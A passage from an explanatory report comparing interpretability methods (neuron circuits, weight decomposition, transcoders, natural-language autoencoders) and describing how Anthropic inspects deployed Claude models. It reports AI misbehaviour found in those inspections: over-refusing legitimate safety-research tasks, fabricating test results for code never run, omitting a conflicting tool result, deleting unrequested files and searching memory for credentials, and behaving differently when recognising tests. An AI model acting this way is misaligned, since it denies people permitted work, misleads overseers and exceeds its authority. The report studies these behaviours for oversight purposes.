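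$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the scores of the two verb forms, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every candidate node set to its average value. If the full model scores "are" 4 points above the other form, the fully averaged model scores both equally, and the circuit scores "are" 3.8 points higher, the faithfulness is 0.95.

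About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. Averaging those neurons and leaving the rest intact removed nearly all of the model's preference. The neuron circuits were as small as circuits made of autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse because they used the coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' own activations, just after the nonlinear function. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with a better way to estimate each neuron's importance, which also needs one backward pass instead of ten.

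They also repeated the Dallas experiment in Llama. Small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as the one from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. The experiment had no reconstruction error and needed no dictionary, so anyone with the model can try it with little compute.

However, verb agreement is a simple task, and the researchers tested each circuit on sentences with the same pattern as those used to find it. They also averaged all the other neurons at once, which can miss parts whose effects cancel. A small circuit may also be hard to read. Each neuron in this model has 12,288 weights, so a circuit of 200 neurons may contain about 2.5 million. A neuron that matters for verbs may also have other functions.

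Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, also from 2026, are further removed from the weights. One language model describes an activation vector in ordinary prose, and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards a close match, so the description has to convey what the vector contains. A reader gets a few sentences instead of a list of feature labels. But a close match doesn't prove that every statement in the description is true, because the second model might rely on wording that means something different to a person. The descriptions also don't explain how the weights produced the vector.

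### Both methods on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues made the most direct comparison between weight parts and features. They replaced all four MLPs of their model with either VPD parts or transcoder features and measured how much the loss rose. When each method used its standard training, VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active parts. This held whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP, or how many numbers the active parts contained in total.

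That comparison favors VPD, because VPD trains on the model's final predictions while standard transcoders train on each layer's output. The team therefore also trained transcoders on the final predictions, in three ways. In one, each layer received input that included the errors of earlier replacements. In another, each layer received its input from the original model. In the third, they replaced only one layer at a time. They then tested every method under all of these conditions.

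| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
| Transcoders trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders equaled or beat VPD when the test matched their training, but did far worse when it didn't. A replacement that copied each MLP accurately should do about equally well in every test, so these transcoders had evidently learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD was more consistent, partly because its training removes randomly chosen parts from randomly chosen matrices and so includes conditions similar to all three tests.

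Although VPD was consistent, it lost accuracy. Its loss rose by at least 0.32 in every test, which means the model typically gave the right token about a quarter less probability. The loss rose by only 0.23 in the main experiment, where the team removed the unneeded parts from all the attention and MLP matrices, so the two measurements must differ in some other way.

VPD also had considerable advantages in this comparison. It was trained on about 13 billion tokens, while each transcoder was trained on 500 million. A transcoder also selects its features from the activations at one position in one layer, whereas VPD's importance network uses every layer and position, including later text. The importance it assigns to an early part of the model can therefore depend on what the model computes afterward. A fairer test would give the transcoders a similar network for selecting features and as much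 training.

In the intruder test of readability, VPD did about as well as standard transcoders once the team ignored parts with an importance below 0.1, and better than transcoders trained on the final predictions. But this test used the small model for which the team had developed VPD, and transcoders did better in Cao and colleagues' tests on larger models.

### Is a transcoder already a weight decomposition?

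Cao and colleagues argue that the two approaches are more similar than they seem. In their formula, each part $c$ of a weight matrix contributes $g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c$ to the output, where $g_c$ is 1 or 0. If $g_c$ is 1 exactly when $v_c\cdot x$ is positive, then $g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_c\cdot x)$, and the formula describes a transcoder without biases. Each transcoder feature is thus a column multiplied by a row, like a VPD subcomponent.

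Researchers can therefore subtract such a part from the model's actual weights. Cao's team subtracted parts that seemed to affect one particular feature. In Gemma, subtracting the chosen transcoder parts produced a change 4.3 times as concentrated on that feature as subtracting random ones did. For VPD the ratio was 0.5, worse than random. In Qwen the ratios were 2.5 for the transcoder and 0.9 for VPD. But none of these edits was precise. With the transcoder in Gemma, the change in the chosen feature was only about 1% as large as the changes in all the others.

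The argument depends on what counts as a decomposition. A transcoder's parts need not add up to the original matrix, as the four-part copying mechanism shows. Each part can be right whenever it is on, yet the parts can sum to twice the matrix. A part's meaning can also depend on its threshold, which a single weight matrix doesn't have.

The argument also covers only transcoders that imitate a single matrix. Transcoders usually imitate a whole MLP, which has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them, so their parts have no single matrix to add up to. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that such a wide replacement can carry out computations that the original layer could not. It may then reproduce the outputs by a different method, and may not keep matching the model on unfamiliar inputs. VPD's parts are always pieces of the original weights, though they may not be the right pieces.

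Transcoders are the better source of hypotheses about a large model, because they work at that scale and inspectors can test their features in the original model. They can't support a claim that nothing is missing, because part of the computation remains in the error nodes and attention patterns. A decomposition that adds up to the weights could in principle support that claim, but so far only for small models, and only if people could also read all the parts and their interactions.

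### The two approaches side by side

The table takes the best published result for each entry, so no single method has all the strengths in its column.

| | Reading parts of the weights | Reading features |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A rank-one or sparse piece of a weight matrix | A direction in the activations, a transcoder feature or a neuron |
| Largest model covered across its layers | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | Claude 3.5 Haiku, size unpublished |
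| Largest model covered in part | One matrix of Qwen3.5-27B | One layer of GPT-4 |
| Coverage | All attention and MLP matrices in small models, without embeddings | Approximate MLP outputs, with attention patterns taken as given |
| Cost | For VPD on 67 million parameters, 13 billion tokens of training and a selector network of about 540 million parameters | Dictionaries of up to 30 million features, or no dictionary for plain neurons |
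| Test of faithfulness | Remove unneeded parts in the most damaging combination, or edit a part and check the predicted change | Suppress or swap features in the original model and check its answer |
| Known gaps | Weak resistance to an adversary, different parts in each run, poor VPD results on larger models, unexplained interactions | Reconstruction error, unexplained attention, interference, feature splitting, useful graphs for only about a quarter of prompts |

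## Practice: what has been inspected in deployed models, and who does the reading

Anthropic inspects its Claude models internally before releasing them and publishes some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic reports that its researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one middle layer of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and extracted directions that correspond to emotions and personality traits. They also trained an activation verbalizer, a language model that turns an activation vector into a short description. To test what a direction does, they added it to the residual stream, a technique called steering, and observed how the model's behavior changed.

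All of these tools work on activations. Anthropic's attribution graphs for some models come closest to reading parameters, because the strength of a connection depends partly on the model's own attention weights. However, the graphs replace the model's MLPs with transcoders. No laboratory appears to have published a reading of a released frontier model's weights.

The inspected network also often differs slightly from the one people use. Anthropic studied several early versions of Mythos Preview and warns that their behavior may not represent the final model's. As with a pruned copy, someone would have to check each finding again on the released version.

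### A refusal that looked like an excuse

The UK AI Security Institute told Anthropic that two predecessors of Claude Opus 4.6 had refused some of the institute's requests for help with research. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic reports that the new model refused 14% of reasonable safety-research tasks in a test, down from around 60% for the earlier models. In one case, a user wanted software that would disguise test prompts so that a model couldn't recognize them as tests. Opus 4.6 refused because it said this would undermine safety evaluations, although the purpose was to improve them.

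To check whether this reason was a cover story, the researchers looked at which autoencoder features were active and used an early activation verbalizer to describe the activations. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's text, before the model had written anything. No further features for concealment or false excuses became active while the model gave its reasons. Anthropic concludes that the model refused because it had classified the request as harmful.

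The active features are fairly good evidence for this. The absence of active deception features is weaker evidence, because an autoencoder may have no feature for a rare kind of deception. Suppressing the harmful-request features and checking whether the refusal disappeared would have been a stronger test.

### A simulation that never ran

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, describes a broader search for places where a model's activations conflict with what it writes. In one conversation, the model could not run code, but it wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second had won decisively in its test runs. A natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose, produced descriptions such as "never actually ran it in the session" at those words.

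The conversation alone shows that the test results were false. The descriptions add evidence that the model represented them as false, which would make the report a fabrication rather than a mistake. But activations also carry information about the conversation, including the lack of code tools, and the autoencoder might have inferred the fabrication from that. Anthropic had warned that the verbalizer it used on Mythos Preview could invent details, and gave more weight to ideas that recurred at several positions. In this case, several descriptions mentioned fabrication.

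A second method can help settle such doubts. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* retells a case from Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6 in which the answer to an arithmetic problem was 491, but a code tool returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. According to the autoencoder's description, the model had computed the answer in advance and was attending to that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph supported this description.

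In the other case, a model answered in the wrong language. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian at a point in the prompt before the word "vodka". Anthropic then searched the training data and found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose responses were still in the original language. The descriptions had suggested a hypothesis, and this search confirmed it without relying on the autoencoder.

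### What a feature's name leaves out

Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took destructive actions, such as deleting files nobody had asked them to delete. To find out why, Anthropic cut real transcripts off just before the destructive step and let the model continue many times with different directions added. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Adding frustration, paranoia, or traits like "cautious" and "perfectionist" had the opposite effect.

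A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" behaved even less predictably. It was active in an episode where the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Both weakening and strengthening the feature reduced the searching. The model went back to ordinary methods when the feature was weakened, and stopped and refused when it was strengthened. Someone who had only the label would probably have predicted that strengthening the feature would increase risky behavior.

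These experiments are good evidence of what the directions do, since the researchers changed them and observed the model's behavior, but they don't show how the weights produce the effect. Anthropic also tried to trace how the later stages of training changed the model's behavior. It found it hard to tie the changes to particular internal representations, partly because a feature's effects could change during training. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better.

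### Tests that the model recognizes

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it has recognized them. Anthropic used the verbalizer to look for such recognition in simulated audits of Mythos Preview. The verbalizer found no sign of it in 83% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and clear signs in 7.6%. In most of the clear cases, the model had written nothing about a test. In about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own coding sessions, the verbalizer found recognition in seven, or 0.3%.

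The contrast suggests that the verbalizer was detecting something real. Anthropic also built a second detector, a direction that separates prompts that mention a test from similar prompts that don't. But the two detectors agreed only weakly, so the 7.6% is a rough figure.

The rate seems to be rising in newer models, although the latest figures cannot be compared with the 7.6% because the method has changed. Anthropic now scores whole transcripts and counts those in which recognizing a test appears to have shaped one of the model's choices. The share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the recognition changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

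The objection is fair, because Anthropic had already run a suitable experiment on an earlier model. When researchers suppressed the directions for recognizing tests in a version of Mythos Preview, it cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, while deception and power-seeking hardly changed. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5.2's frequent suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. The company's safety assessment combines interpretability with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

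### Language models as readers

Language models now do most of the reading in these inspections. For Mythos 5.1, monitoring software picked out transcripts with worrying behavior. A Claude-based investigator went through them with the natural language autoencoder and noted where the activations and the text differed. Claude then sorted the findings into groups for people to review, so several networks had selected and described the evidence before a person saw it.

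Natural-language descriptions have the advantages of speed and accessibility. Anthropic points out that it takes trained researchers to interpret the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, whereas anyone can read a sentence. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) state in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or faithful.

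The evidence that the descriptions are useful is indirect. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's likely occupation. AI agents with the tool also did better than other agents at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. This shows that the descriptions help AI agents, but not how much they help people.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in an older model. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the neuron's actual activity. People who compared several descriptions of a neuron tended to prefer the higher-scoring ones, and did so more consistently when the scores were further apart.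 However, most of the descriptions scored poorly, and the test didn't measure a neuron's effect on the rest of the network.

Agreement between two language models is weaker evidence than agreement with a person, because both models may make the same mistake. They may also grade models like themselves too leniently. Mythos 5.1 graded bad behavior 0.1 points more favorably on a ten-point scale when told that Claude was responsible. That difference is too small to matter much, but it measures only one kind of shared bias. Results also depend on which language model is used, as the tests of single-weight descriptions showed.

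### Does it count if only a network can read it?

The best argument for counting a language model's reading as human inspection is that people rarely inspect complicated things unaided. A biologist accepts what a microscope shows without deriving the optics each time. Mathematicians accept proofs with too many cases to check by hand if a program has checked them. Finding an explanation is also much harder than testing one, as the results on circuit search showed. If a language model proposes that two weight parts supply "np" and "pd", a person can test this by swapping them, and the result doesn't depend on who proposed it.

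The argument against using a network as the reader is that nobody has read that network either. Both halves of a natural language autoencoder start as copies of the model under inspection, so a person who distrusts the model has little reason to trust the autoencoder. A proof checker is different because it can be a short program with exact rules that people have examined line by line. A person can test the claims a language model makes, but will find it much harder to notice what the model has left out.

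Spot checks only partly solve this. If reviewers tested 300 randomly chosen descriptions and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the descriptions were wrong. In the GPT-2 Small decomposition, which has 442,368 parts, that would still allow more than 4,000 wrong descriptions, and the description of the most important part might be among them.

This report's definition requires that people themselves be able to give a complete and faithful account of a network, so a network that only another network can read doesn't qualify. But a machine reader can make particular claims about a network inspectable if those claims are precise enough for people to test by experiment. The numpy swap meets this condition, while a claim about what a model "knows" usually doesn't until someone derives a testable prediction from it.

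### How much understanding is enough?

Researchers disagree about whether complete understanding is worth pursuing. Barez and colleagues distinguish six research orientations, including an ambitious one that aims for complete mechanistic understanding and a pragmatic one that focuses on specific safety tasks.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI are trying to explain models at the level of single neurons and weights, which they call a very ambitious bet. They accept that reading a model's written reasoning is more useful today, but consider it brittle because that reasoning may stop being informative. They think explanations based on neurons and weights require fewer assumptions and so deserve more confidence.

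They have two proposals for dealing with scale. One is to build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3 and use its recurring circuit patterns as a guide to larger models. GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. Sparse training currently takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, so an equivalent would take $3\times10^{25}$ to $3\times10^{26}$. The lower figure is close to outside estimates for GPT-4, so a large laboratory could train one, and improvements in training methods since 2020 would reduce the compute needed. Keeping such a model readable is the harder problem. Even a readable one would help with frontier models only if those models use similar circuits.

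The other proposal is to make a sparse copy of part of a frontier model, trained only on a narrow and important kind of behavior, such as deception. This would need far less computation and would apply to a model people use. But as with targeted decomposition, someone would have to choose the right examples in advance, and the copy might produce the behavior differently from the original.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, Lee Sharkey of Goodfire, who helped develop parameter decomposition, gives a different reason for going beyond features. Researchers might find separate activation patterns for cats in different positions, although the network treats them all as cats. They have to study the network's computations to learn which distinctions it uses. According to the interview notes, a function such as deception might also appear in many different input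 directions, which an autoencoder would struggle to identify as one concept. The notes include the caveat that no decomposition is the objectively right one, since every method divides something continuous into separate pieces.

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now argues for the pragmatic approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend starting from a concrete safety problem, choosing a task that measures progress on it, and trying the simplest method first. Earlier that year, the team had found that detectors built on sparse autoencoder features were worse than simple linear ones at recognizing harmful requests, which is one reason for this advice. The team then gave autoencoders a lower priority. In the paper's leading example of useful work, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being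 tested, using only a simple steering direction and without having to explain the circuit behind it.

Anthropic's later inspections mostly support Nanda's position. In them, Anthropic answered specific questions about behavior that researchers had already noticed, without explaining the model as a whole. The ambitious camp's best reply is that only a complete account could rule out something worrying. Nobody has such an account for a general language model of any size, so only partial evidence is available for now.

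In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that complex systems seldom reduce to simple mechanisms, and that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They also point to years of promising methods that produced few practical results. They think AI researchers should begin with large-scale patterns in a model's representations, just as meteorologists predict storms without following individual molecules.

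The point about length is strong for a model's stored facts but weaker for its algorithms. Gao's team predicted the bracket-counting error from a circuit, and researchers who ignored circuits might never have looked for it. But Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend reading and steering broad representations instead, which closely resembles what Anthropic did in its experiments with emotions. Anthropic found, without tracing a circuit, that steering a model toward "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely.
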